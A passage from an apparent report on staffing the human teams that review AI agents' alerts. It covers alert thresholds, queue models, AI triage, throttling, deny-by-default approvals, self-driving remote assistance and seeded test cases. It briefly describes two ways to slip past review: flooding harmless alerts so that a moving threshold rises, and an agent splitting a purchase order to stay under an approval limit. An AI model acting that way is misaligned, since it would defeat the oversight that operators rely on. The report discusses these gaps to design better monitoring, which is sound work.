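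| Threshold (all figures invented) | False alerts a week | Dangerous alerts a week | Dangerous cases no longer seen | Mean wait | Dangers caught after a wait of 10 minutes or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6,028 | 20 | 0 | 10.5 minutes | 11.5 |
| 60 | 5,022 | 18 | 2 | 2.1 minutes | 15.1 |
| 70 | 4,017 | 15 | 5 | 0.5 minutes | 13.4 |
| 80 | 2,006 | 10 | 10 | under a second | 9.0 |

Moving from 50 to 60 removes about 1,000 false alerts a week and cuts the wait by four-fifths, at the price of two dangerous cases that nobody sees. If the agents stop and wait for review, this is a bad trade, because a late review prevents the harm as well as a prompt one. The team then catches 18 dangers a week at a threshold of 50 and fewer at every higher setting. If the agents carry on, 60 is the best of the four, since long waits do more damage than the two unseen cases. (Turan's simulation also favoured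 partial review, but there the reason was tired reviewers.)

When a team raises its alert threshold, the cases below it never become alerts, so the statistics don't count them as late or missed. The shorter queue also removes the most visible argument for hiring a ninth reviewer, which makes the threshold hard to lower again.

A higher threshold makes the most sense when the team is overloaded. Eight people can review 40 alerts an hour, so if 45 arrive, at least five must go unread, and it is better to skip those with the lowest scores than those that arrive last. If 36 arrive, the team has time to read them all, and the company can put the six lowest-scoring alerts each hour at the back of the queue instead of discarding them. The other 30 then wait 4.2 minutes on average, and the low-scoring ones wait 42 minutes. Moving alerts back in the queue seems clearly better than a threshold of 60,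 unless a review after 42 minutes is useless.

### Thresholds that move with the backlog

A fixed threshold discards the same cases when reviewers are idle as it does during a burst of alerts. Wang and Rachev (2026) work out how the threshold should change in *Operating Imperfect AI*. In their model, tasks arrive at random, each with a risk score *s*, and a controller either lets the AI decide or sends the task to a team of human experts. The controller sets only the threshold, based on the number of tasks with the experts, *q*, and the AI's current reliability, *θ*. This reliability can *drift*, meaning that the same score comes to imply more errors than before.

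The controller should send a task to a person if

*A*(*s*, *θ*) ≥ *h* + *V*(*q* + 1, *θ*) − *V*(*q*, *θ*)

*A* is the expected cost of letting the AI decide, *h* is the direct cost of a review, and *V* is the expected total future cost. The difference between the two *V* terms is the *shadow price* of capacity, which is the cost of the delay that one more task causes for the others.

In Wang and Rachev's simulation, a review costs 2 and *A* is 50*s*², or 100*s*² during drift. With a shadow price of zero, tasks that score above 0.2 go to a person, because 50 × 0.2² = 2. During drift the threshold is 0.14. If a long queue raises the shadow price to 6 (an invented value), the thresholds rise to 0.4 and 0.28. With the simulation's score distribution, the share of tasks that people review then falls from 66% to 23% in normal times and from 80% to 46% during drift.

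Wang and Rachev prove that the best threshold never falls as the queue grows. They also conclude that it should fall when drift makes the AI less reliable. This assumes that the added risk in each automated decision, which is a reason to review more, matters at least as much as the need to save capacity for the extra reviews to come. They consider this assumption typical where a missed error does far more harm than a delay, which is probably true of alert review.

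A third result is that no threshold can keep the workload manageable if the cases that safety rules require people to review exceed the team's capacity on average, weighted by how often the AI is in each state. Suppose the eight reviewers must see 28 cases an hour normally and 70 during drift. If drift takes up 20% of the time, the average is 36.4 cases an hour, which is within the team's capacity of 40. At 30% it is 40.6, and the company has to hire, accept fewer tasks, or break its own rule. Waits can be long even when the average is within capacity, because eight hours of drift would still leave a backlog of 240 cases that takes another 20 hours to clear.

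The simulation compares the optimal policy with a fixed threshold and with a threshold that follows the backlog but ignores drift.

| Policy | Total cost | Tasks with the experts | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Follows the backlog only | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Follows backlog and drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

Nearly all the saving comes from following the backlog. Knowing about drift reduces the total cost by only a further 3.5%, although it almost halves severe errors.

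These savings, including the claimed 55%, are doubtful, though. Wang and Rachev write that the fixed threshold builds up massive queues, yet it has the shortest queue in their own results. Its reported cost and queue length match a threshold of about 0.64, which would send only 3% of tasks to people. With their stated parameters, a fixed threshold of 0.3 would send 42% and cost about 23 a minute, less than their optimal policy. The costs are "normalized" in some unexplained way, which may account for part of the discrepancy. They also give the team's capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, but five experts at 1.2 each can do only 6. The argument for the shape of the policy doesn't depend on these numbers.

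The model also assumes that the controller detects drift as soon as it begins. Drift lasts five minutes on average in the simulation, so it would probably end before a real monitor had collected enough evidence to detect it. Reviewers in the model never tire or make mistakes, a simplification that Wang and Rachev acknowledge.

With AI agents, someone can also exploit a moving threshold to keep a dangerous action from being reviewed. They can trigger a few hundred harmless alerts, wait for the threshold to rise, and then act just below it. *Queue & AI* notes that attackers who learn a fixed checking rule can similarly aim just below it, and suggests randomising some of the checks. The company could also cap the threshold, however long the queue gets.

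### Matching cases to reviewers

A threshold determines only whether a person sees a case. In research on *learning to defer*, software learns when to pass a decision to a human, and it can also take account of which human would receive it. Wang and Rachev criticise much of this work for treating human opinions as available at a fixed price. In a team of fixed size, a reviewer who is working on one case is unavailable for another.

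Suppose three cases arrive together, and a generalist and a specialist each have time for one. The table gives the expected harm from a wrong decision, which is the chance of each kind of error times the harm it does.

| Case (invented costs) | AI decides alone | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Second | 40 | 35 | 8 |
| Third | 12 | 9 | 6 |

If the software takes the cases in order and gives each to the best person still free, the specialist gets the first case, the generalist gets the second, and the AI decides the third, for a total cost of 52. If it considers all three together, it gives the first to the generalist and saves the specialist for the second, where her skill matters most. The total cost is then 30, and each person still reviews one case.

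DeCCaF, short for deferral under cost and capacity constraints, applies this idea to larger teams. It learns from past decisions how likely each reviewer is to be wrong on a given case, then searches for the assignment of the whole batch with the lowest expected cost, within a limit on each reviewer's caseload. It can learn from records in which only one person judged each case, which is what most organisations have. Its developers tested it on fraud detection with simulated analysts, so the test shows that the optimisation works when reviewers have stable, learnable patterns of error, but not whether real reviewers have such patterns.

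An oversight team would struggle to measure how many dangerous alerts each reviewer catches. Each of the company's 45 reviewers sees about 20 dangerous alerts a year. A reviewer who catches 90% of them finds 18 and one who catches 80% finds 16, a difference that could easily be chance. The team could learn much faster how often each reviewer escalates false alarms, so the software would have far more data on those errors than on missed dangerous alerts, which are more serious. The method also requires waiting to collect a batch of cases to choose from, and it sends the hardest cases to the same few people all day.

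The evidence for methods that improve with use is similarly thin. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses analysts' feedback to learn when to hand them an alert. It reportedly reduced handovers by 37%, but the feedback was simulated on benchmark data, and the developers did not disclose the baselines they compared it with.

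### Letting AI sort the alerts

A company can put a second filter between the monitor and the team instead of raising the threshold. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed cybersecurity research from 2015 to 2026 on such filters and on software that ranks alerts, connects related ones, or helps analysts investigate. Some reported gains are large. A system called DeepCASE cut analysts' workload by 90.5% by grouping similar sequences of events so that analysts could judge a whole group at once. Another system removed 53% of false positives at a real company.

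Only 9 of the 87 core studies have evidence from real operations. Six of these are peer-reviewed tests of a working system, two are weaker studies by vendors or in preprints, and one only measures an alert stream. The other 78 rely on public benchmarks, simulations or limited data. Just one of the 87 tested a method in more than one environment. Ndichu and colleagues co-wrote five of the core studies themselves, including four of the nine with field evidence. They advise readers to treat the reported results in general as upper bounds.

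A filter can look safer than it is when a study reports its misses as a share of all cases. DeepCASE underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases, but in one large security centre that the survey cites, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. If a filter with DeepCASE's error rate ran there and all its errors fell on attacks, it could hide up to a tenth of them. A company should therefore ask what share of *dangerous* alerts a filter removes. According to the survey, production systems typically aim for less than 2%. At 2%, the running example, with 17 dangerous alerts a week, would lose about one every three weeks. Raising the threshold from 50 to 60 lost 10% of dangerous alerts.

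A good filter is better than a higher threshold because it uses more information than one risk score. Like a higher threshold, however, it can miss attacks designed to look harmless, and the survey found that studies of filters in real use seldom test for this. A filter built on the same model as the monitor may also miss the same things the monitor does.

### AI that prepares the review

AI can also leave every alert in the queue but make each one quicker to review, for instance by summarising a transcript or drafting a verdict. In the largest trial in the survey, Microsoft's Security Copilot made 149 novice security analysts 26% faster and 7% more accurate. At that speed, the eight reviewers could handle about 50 alerts an hour instead of 40. But Microsoft was testing its own product, the trial was not blinded, and nobody has replicated it independently. In a ten-month preprint study, 45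 working analysts most often used GPT-4 to understand, analyse or write commands. The study did not measure whether their investigations improved.

Even real time savings can lengthen the queue. *Queue & AI* analyses a team that either does each task by hand or checks an AI's draft. Most drafts need only a short check, but a few contain errors that slip through and come back as long repairs. The average time per task falls while the times become more uneven, and uneven handling times lengthen waits. With *m* for the mean human time per task, *v* for its standard deviation divided by the mean, and *ρ* for utilisation, AI help shortens the mean wait only if

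(1 + *v*²) with AI ÷ (1 + *v*²) without AI < (*m* without AI ÷ *m* with AI)² × (1 − *ρ* with AI) ÷ (1 − *ρ* without AI)

The left side is the increase in unevenness. The right side is the increase the queue can absorb, which grows with the time saved and with how busy the team was before.

In the paper's example, manual tasks take an hour on average and vary little (*v*² = 0.10). An AI draft takes half an hour to check, but 15% of drafts lead to repairs that average 2 hours 20 minutes. The mean drops to 51 minutes and *v*² rises to 1.25. The paper's formula gives these waits:

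| Utilisation without AI | Mean wait without AI | Mean wait with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 75% | 1 hour 39 minutes | 1 hour 41 minutes |
| 90% | 4 hours 57 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |

AI help lengthens waits when utilisation is below about 76% and shortens them when it is higher. The paper's discussion incorrectly says that the increase in waits is worst in systems close to capacity.

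This effect is a more serious worry for a lone specialist than for the running example's pool of eight, where one long repair occupies only one reviewer. The formula treats the whole team as one server that takes one task at a time, which is why the example, at 75%, seems to fall just inside the range where the wait rises. If AI help cut the 12-minute reviews by the same 15%, with the same change in unevenness, the mean wait would fall from 1.2 minutes to 0.7 under the usual approximation for several reviewers. It would rise only if *v*² exceeded about 2.7.

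If a team is already overloaded, the AI must first save enough human time to bring the load below capacity. At 42 alerts an hour, the offered load is 8.4. If AI help saves 1.8 minutes per assisted alert, after subtracting the time for later repairs, reviewers must use it on more than 32% of alerts to stop the backlog from growing. If another department does the repairs, the saving will look larger than it is.

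Reviewers also have to decide which drafts to check. According to *Queue & AI*, the most efficient rule is to check a draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds

cost of the delay from an hour of checking ÷ (speed at which checking finds errors × loss from an escaped error)

The numerator grows with congestion, which raises the cut-off, so reviewers check fewer drafts when they are busy. In one of the paper's examples, risky drafts become more common and the cut-off rises from 11% to 33%. A draft with a 30% chance of error, which a reviewer would have checked before, now goes through unread. For agents that can do irreversible damage, teams should set the loss from an escaped error high enough to keep the cut-off low even at the busiest times.

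### Slowing the agents down

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that organisations also limit what the agents do when reviewers have too much work. An organisation should set a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk and track signs of strain, such as the age of the oldest requests, approvals per hour and the time spent on each. If the load passes the limit, the organisation has to delay the agents' work, pause low-priority agents, or bring in more reviewers.

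Adding delay reduces the rate of alerts because agents raise alerts as they act. If each agent makes a decision every 80 seconds, as the public figures suggest Anthropic's agents do, a 20-second pause before each decision cuts the number of decisions per hour by a fifth. Alerts would fall in proportion, from 36 an hour to about 29, and the mean wait would drop from 10.5 minutes to less than two. But every task would take 25% longer, including the great majority that never raise an alert.

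The company can also pause some agents completely and let the others run as normal. After the burst of 120 alerts, eight reviewers needed 12 hours to catch up while new alerts kept arriving at the usual 30 an hour. If the company paused half of its 30,000 agents, only 15 new alerts would arrive each hour, and the team would catch up in 4.8 hours. The company would lose 72,000 hours of agent time. That may be acceptable if the paused agents were doing overnight work of little value to the business. Such work can still be risky, because an agent on a trivial task can raise a serious alert, and reviewers still have to check what it did before the pause.

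The main argument for throttling is that reviewers still see every alert, so it doesn't trade safety for speed as a higher threshold does. But it only postpones much of the work. The paused agents' tasks wait in a queue the oversight team doesn't see, and they raise their alerts when the agents restart. Throttling therefore suits a temporary surge. If the shortage of reviewers is lasting, throttling amounts to running fewer agents, which may be the right answer but should be an explicit decision.

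Reid and colleagues recommend these limits but report no test of them. Limits will also meet resistance, because the people whose agents they slow usually aren't the ones who gain from careful review. They probably have to take effect automatically, or a manager under deadline pressure will waive them.

### Refusing when nobody answers

When requests would wait too long, an organisation using Besanson's SARC framework can add operators, block a type of action outright, tighten the escalation rule, or deny any request that nobody answers in time. Tightening the rule here means escalating earlier, which gives people more notice but also sends them more requests. This can make delays worse if the team is already behind.

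SARC requires actions to be denied by default when no operator is available in time. Besanson argues that the opposite default, letting the action go ahead, would switch oversight off whenever the team is busy. The argument is convincing for actions that are safe to refuse, such as a large purchase order.

The harm from letting a request time out depends on what the system does next. In Besanson's algorithm, an agent makes a new plan and continues if an operator denies its request, but its run ends if the request times out. Ending the run prevents the agent from flooding the queue with repeat requests, but it also means that a shortage of reviewers can destroy hours of unrelated work. Users who lose work often enough will press for a looser rule, much as Codex users were tempted to switch approvals off.

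A gentler option is to tell the agents the rules in advance, so that they plan around them and ask less often. If the company doubled its fleet and this halved the rate of alerts per agent, the eight reviewers would still get 30 alerts an hour. Without that reduction, the company would need seven more seats to keep the mean wait as short. Besanson treats such planning as a way to save effort, not as a safeguard, and keeps every check in place. This caution is justified because an agent that knows orders of €50,000 need approval can also avoid it by placing two orders of €30,000.

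### Aurora's trucks and Waymo's cars

Two self-driving companies differ in how they handle a vehicle's question that remote staff don't answer in time. Aurora's vehicles have to be safe without an answer. According to Interiano's letter to Senator Markey, a driverless truck that gets no reply, for whatever reason, performs a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Staffing then affects how often trucks are late but should not affect their safety.

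Waymo's cars also stood still by default when they got no answer in the San Francisco blackout, but this was unsafe because they stopped at intersections and in traffic, where a stationary car can block an ambulance. Waymo ended the surge by suspending its service and directing cars to pull over and park, which is close to what an Aurora truck is meant to do on its own. Its longer-term remedy was to have the cars send fewer confirmation requests. It described these checks as a precaution from its early deployment, and gave the cars information about outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively".

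There is a good case for Waymo's change, because the cars can already cross dark intersections by themselves and a check that leaves the fleet stuck in an emergency may cause more danger than it prevents. If the checks were mostly redundant, removing them reduces safety only slightly and frees staff for harder questions.

The objection is that Waymo removed human checks in the same conditions that had overwhelmed its staff. The most useful evidence would be how often agents who received such a request told the car not to go, but Waymo's account of the outage doesn't include this number. If agents almost never did so, the checks were a waste of time, but if they did so once in a hundred requests, a city-wide blackout would produce dozens of crossings that a person would have stopped.

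Aurora's rule avoids that objection but interrupts service, and it depends on having somewhere safe to stop. One truck on the shoulder of a Texas freeway is a minor inconvenience, but if a shared fault made a hundred trucks pull over within a few minutes, they could fill the available places. Some might also need a person's help to restart, so staff would still have a queue to work through. In its letter, Aurora describes the rule as a design requirement and gives no figures on how often trucks have used it.

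A company can also combine the two approaches by cutting the questions that people almost always answer the same way and giving the system a safe fallback for the rest. A fallback is usually easier to provide for an AI agent than for a self-driving car, because the agent can stop without blocking a road. The exception is when the agent is halfway through a change to a live database.

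## Checking the estimate against the real team

A company can test a staffing model on its own records before relying on it, and then test the reviewers themselves.

### Replaying the log

In a *replay*, the planner runs the simulation with the arrival times and staffing logged during a real period, then compares the simulated waits with the recorded ones. Siddiqui and Perera (2026) did this in *RehearsalBench* for a simulator of bank call centres that they use to test AI models as managers. They estimated handling times and other inputs from one bank's records for January to June 1999, then replayed July to December. They also replayed a second bank's records from 2001 to 2003. They set the criteria for a good match before each test, which makes it harder to excuse a poor match afterwards.

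The simulator reproduced the aggregate outcomes at both banks. It used the true arrival times, so the test covers the queue model but not the forecast of arrivals. An alert team should run a second replay with the arrivals it would have forecast. If only the second replay fails to match the real outcomes, the error comes from the forecast.

The predicted and actual mean waits can be close even when the model is badly wrong about the busiest hours, when accuracy matters most. Suppose the model predicts a mean wait of 2.1 minutes for the running example and the logged mean is 2.3 (again invented figures). In the week's eight busiest hours, which bring 320 of the 5,040 alerts, the model predicts 10 minutes and the actual mean is 25. In the other hours it predicts 1.6 minutes and the actual mean is 0.8. The two errors nearly cancel in the weekly mean. The planner should pick the busiest hours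 by the number of alerts that arrived, not by how long they waited. The longest waits are partly due to chance, so even a correct model would tend to underestimate waits in hours chosen that way.

A common reason for underestimating waits is that some people on the roster are not working. *An Uncertainty Quantification Method for Inexact Simulation Models* (2017) found that a call-centre simulation underestimated waits when many operators were present, and suggests this cause. If the log in the running example showed a mean wait of 7.4 minutes, the eight seats would be performing like seven. The call-centre data also had no periods with five or nine operators, so nobody could check the simulation's predictions for those numbers. A company considering a ninth seat has the same problem unless nine people were on duty during some past hours.

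### Unread alerts in the log

Suppose reviewers close one alert in five within seconds, without reading it. The mean handling time in the log is then about 9.6 minutes instead of 12. Using that figure, Erlang C predicts that with seven seats, only 2.8% of reviews would start late, well within the target. If the seven reviewers read every alert, 27% of reviews would start late. The planner should leave unread closures out of the average handling time but keep them in the arrival rate.

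Records with very short times need checking before anyone fits a model to them. In the bank data that *To Wait or Not to Wait* (2018) analyses, about 26% of calls had a recorded wait of zero or one second. A similar cluster in an alert log could come from reviewers who were free or from software that closes duplicates, and only the first is evidence about the team. Cases still open when the log ends also make handling times look short, because the average leaves out the longest investigations.

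Lapsed alerts distort the measured waits. If an alert lapses after five minutes, the planner knows only that it would have waited longer than five minutes. The *Kaplan–Meier* method uses this partial information. Suppose 100 alerts arrive. Reviewers start 60 within five minutes, 20 lapse at five minutes, reviewers start another 10 before the ten-minute mark, and 10 are still waiting after it. If the planner drops the lapsed alerts, 10 of the other 80, or 12.5%, waited longer than ten minutes. Kaplan–Meier instead multiplies the chances of still waiting at each step. Forty per cent of the alerts waited longer than five minutes, and half of the 20 still in the queue waited longer than ten, so the estimate is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%.

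The method assumes that the lapsed alerts would have waited about as long as the others. If most of them had low priority, the true figure is higher. Siddiqui and Perera use the same method in reverse to estimate callers' patience, because a call that staff answer after two minutes shows only that the caller would wait at least that long.

### The range in which the team meets its target

*Sensitivity analysis* repeats an estimate with different inputs to see when the conclusion changes. For the running example, the table gives the highest value of each input at which 95% of reviews still begin within ten minutes, with the other inputs kept at their base values.

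| Input (invented example) | Base value | Limit with 8 seats | Limit with 9 seats | Limit with 10 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per hour | 30 | 29 | 33 | 38 |
| Mean handling time | 12 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 13.2 minutes | 14.8 minutes |
| Passes that reopen | none | misses already | 10% | 21% |
| Size of one burst a week | none | misses already | about 60 alerts | about 100 alerts |

"Nine seats, for up to 33 alerts an hour and no weekly burst above 60" is more useful than "nine seats" because managers can see what would make the estimate wrong. The weekly burst of 120 alerts from the earlier example would require about eleven seats.

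A table that changes one input at a time can make a team look safer than it is. A team with nine seats can handle 10% more alerts or reviews that take 10% longer. If both happen together, 12% of reviews start late, and the company needs a tenth seat. The planner should also test combinations of changes, especially those with a common cause. For example, a new AI model may produce longer transcripts, which take longer to review, and also raise more alerts.

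The same calculations can show how to combine hiring with other changes. Missouri's social services department estimated that it needed more than 400 people on calls alone to answer 80% of food-assistance calls within two minutes, but it had only 200 to 300 for all tasks. *Due Process on Hold* argues that the department could get the same improvement with fewer new staff if it also shortened calls or required people to renew their benefits less often. At 36 alerts an hour, the company in the running example needs ten seats, or nine if better tools can shorten reviews from 12 minutes to 11.3 without reviewers reading less.

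### Seeded cases

None of these checks measures whether reviewers catch dangerous alerts. For that, Reid and colleagues recommend adding known-bad cases and replays of near misses to the live alert stream. If the right answer to an old case is unclear, the planner can have reviewers judge it with ample time, then compare those verdicts with the ones reviewers reach under a normal load. To distinguish a 90% detection rate in quiet hours from an 80% rate in busy hours, the company in the running example would need about 200 seeded cases in each period.

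Airports do this routinely with *threat image projection*, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the planted image, in case there is also a real threat. Reviewers who find a seeded passage in a real transcript would likewise need to review the transcript again without that passage.

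Screeners catch most of the planted threats. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found a detection rate of 88% at one European airport and cited earlier results of about 80% and 90%. In a study described in *Science Security* (2018), the newsletter of the Swiss research centre CASRA, the detection rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes of high workload and then declined faster.

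*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years, and nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images, but those who did better on the images also did better in the covert tests. Seeded cases are therefore good for comparing people and spotting changes over time, but an oversight team should expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of real dangers than of seeded ones.

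Part of the gap could come from planted images that look artificial. In the 2022 study, screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic in some way, such as a gun placed where no attacker would hide it. But the effect seems small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) estimated that screeners would miss 12.8% of threats instead of 11.7% if none lay at odd angles to the other items. Seeded transcripts could have worse flaws. For example, a reviewer who looks up the agent and finds no record of it will know at once that the case is a test.

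Test cases also become less useful over time. In the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, the detection rate rose above 90%, perhaps because screeners improved or because they had come to recognise the images. As scores clustered near the maximum, the number of images needed to tell good screeners from weaker ones rose from 93 per person to 189. The researchers advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

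The airport planted threats in about 2.9% of bags. At that rate, the company in the running example would add about 150 seeded cases a week, or 30 hours of work. With eight seats, the share of late reviews would rise from 6.7% to 8.8%. The company would then know the team's detection rate each week to within about five percentage points. An individual reviewer would take about 30 weeks to see 100 seeded cases, roughly the number that gave a usable first indication at the airport. Decisions that affect someone's job need at least twice as many cases.

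Seeded cases would also outnumber real dangers by nine to one. Because of the prevalence effect, the measured rate may not last if the company stops seeding.

Tests have to stay secret to be of much use. *Aviation Security* (2016), from the US Government Accountability Office, reports that when the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) brought in outside testers at 40 airports, screeners did worse than in the covert tests that local staff had run. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed covert, and staff at seven of ten airports said they had trouble finding people the screeners wouldn't recognize to carry the test items. An oversight team's tests are also hard to keep secret if its own supervisors write the cases.

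### Surge drills

A *surge drill* tests how well the team recovers from a burst of alerts. The company could release 40 harmless test alerts at once and see whether the backlog clears in about four hours, as the queue model predicts for eight seats. A drill with 120 alerts would be more realistic, but it would make about 340 ordinary alerts late. Even the 40-alert drill would make about 100 late, so the company should run it when the agents' work is low-risk and stop it if a serious alert arrives.

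The time to clear the backlog is a noisy measure, because chance alone can easily change the backlog by 17 alerts over four hours. The number of completed reviews is somewhat better. Eight busy reviewers should finish about 160 in four hours, and fewer than 135 would suggest that they work more slowly than the model assumes. One drill can't establish whether the model's assumed speed is right, but it can reveal practical faults, such as an on-call reviewer whose login has expired.

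Reid and colleagues recommend similar tests of the AI system itself, in which engineers make a service fail, delay its responses or corrupt its output. If the company combined such a test with a drill, it would also learn how many alerts a fault produces, which is the hardest number to guess in a burst scenario.

### Simulated reviewers

Using software that imitates reviewers in place of these tests costs little and disturbs nobody, but the results can be poor evidence about people. For example, in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) used simulated analysts to study whether analysts would miss fewer attacks if the screen showed better-calibrated risk scores and a recommendation that reflects the harm from a miss. Each simulated analyst is a fixed rule. With the ordinary screen, it escalates alerts that score at least 0.5. With the proposed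 screen, it escalates those above about 0.09, along with a few uncertain cases.

With one of the two detection models tested, missed attacks fell from 27,400 to 77. Most of that improvement comes from the lower threshold, and the simulation assumes that analysts always accept the recommendation. The rule also escalates about 33,300 more alerts. At 12 minutes each, they would take one reviewer 6,700 hours, or more than four years of work, but the simulation doesn't include queues or fatigue.

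Chowdhury and Tanvir acknowledge that simulated behaviour can't adequately reflect analysts' reasoning, experience or workload. They also note that they used a single dataset and reduced the decision to escalating or closing an alert. They designed a study with 40 human participants but left it for future work.

Simulated reviewers are still useful for finding errors in a program and for comparing dispatch rules. The results are more informative if planners base the simulated reviewers' decision rules on how real reviewers performed on seeded cases, including where they disagreed. Giving every simulated reviewer the same rule leaves out the variation that made the second-tier workload hard to predict at the Indonesian telecommunications company.

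### When an estimate expires

A staffing estimate holds only while the system and the team stay roughly as they were. A new AI model can change how often agents raise alerts and how long their transcripts are. A new monitor or a different escalation threshold changes both the number and the mix of alerts. More agents mean more alerts and larger bursts. Siddiqui and Perera found that call routing and service levels in the banks' records drifted over time even without a deliberate change, so they drew both from ranges instead of fixing them.

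They also cite the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which misjudged such a change. In July 2025, the bank said it would replace 45 customer-service jobs with an AI voice bot. The bank's staff union then reported rising call volumes, and the bank reversed the decision in August.

AI models can't yet predict the effect well enough to replace measuring it. The ten models in *RehearsalBench* usually got the direction of a change right but overstated the size of several effects. They predicted about five times too many repeat calls after a voice agent was introduced, although the "true" figure there was itself an assumption in the simulator. It is safer to give a new model to a tenth of the agents first. In the running example, those agents would raise about 500 alerts in a week, enough to estimate the new alert rate to within about 9% if the alerts are independent.

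The sensitivity table provides natural expiry limits. With nine seats, the company should redo its estimate if the average passes 33 alerts an hour. That would bring 792 alerts a day, compared with a normal range of about 670 to 770, so a lasting rise would be visible within days. These quantities cover most of the ways in which an estimate can go out of date:

| Quantity to track | What a change may mean |
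|---|---|
| Alerts per 1,000 agent-hours | The model, the monitor or the agents' work has changed |
| Variance of hourly alerts divided by their mean | More alerts share a cause |
| Mean and spread of handling time, without unread closures | Cases have become harder, or reviewers are hurrying |
| Share of alerts that lapse or close unread | The team is falling behind, even if the average wait looks good |
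| Share of cases that reopen | Reviewers make more mistakes or lack information |
| Age of the oldest waiting alert | The dispatch rule neglects some alerts |
| Share of alerts escalated, and of AI decisions overruled | Reviewers have changed their standards or approve by reflex |
| Seeded cases caught in quiet and busy hours | Workload affects detection |
| Gap between predicted and observed late starts | The staffing model needs recalibration |

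Reid and colleagues recommend several of these, including the escalation and override rates and the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch.

Measurement can also stop when equipment changes, which is when it is most useful. GAO reports that after some American airports got new X-ray machines, the TSA had to switch off threat image projection for an extended period because of software problems. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no results from it. A company that replaces its monitor should first check that seeding and logging work with the new one.

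### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can apply few of these tests, because companies seldom publish the inputs. The most systematic attempt to obtain them is Senator Edward J. Markey's inquiry into self-driving vehicles. In February 2026, he sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

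The senator's report does not give the companies' reasons for not publishing their rates. Competition is one plausible motive, since a high rate would show rivals and investors how much a company still depends on people. The companies may also worry that the figures could mislead. Waymo's cars resolve most of their questions before anyone answers, so its rate would depend heavily on whether it counted requests or replies. A company could address that problem by publishing a definition along with the number, so it is a weak reason to publish nothing.

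The companies were more open about where their staff work, which driving licences they hold and, in most cases, how long messages take to travel. Waymo gave average delays of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, while May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds. These network delays don't include the time a request waits for a free agent, which depends on staffing and can be far longer.

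Waymo has about 70 agents for some 3,000 cars, so if every car is on the road, each can use at most 1.4 minutes of an agent's time per hour on average. That time could go to one long request or several short ones. The limit doesn't show how close the agents are to capacity.

An intervention rate would not measure the quality of the advice either. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent, although all seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous instructions. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked the US road safety regulator to investigate the industry's practices and is working on legislation. To check staffing, a regulator would need the arrival rate, handling times,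 seats and waits for the same hours, including the worst ones.
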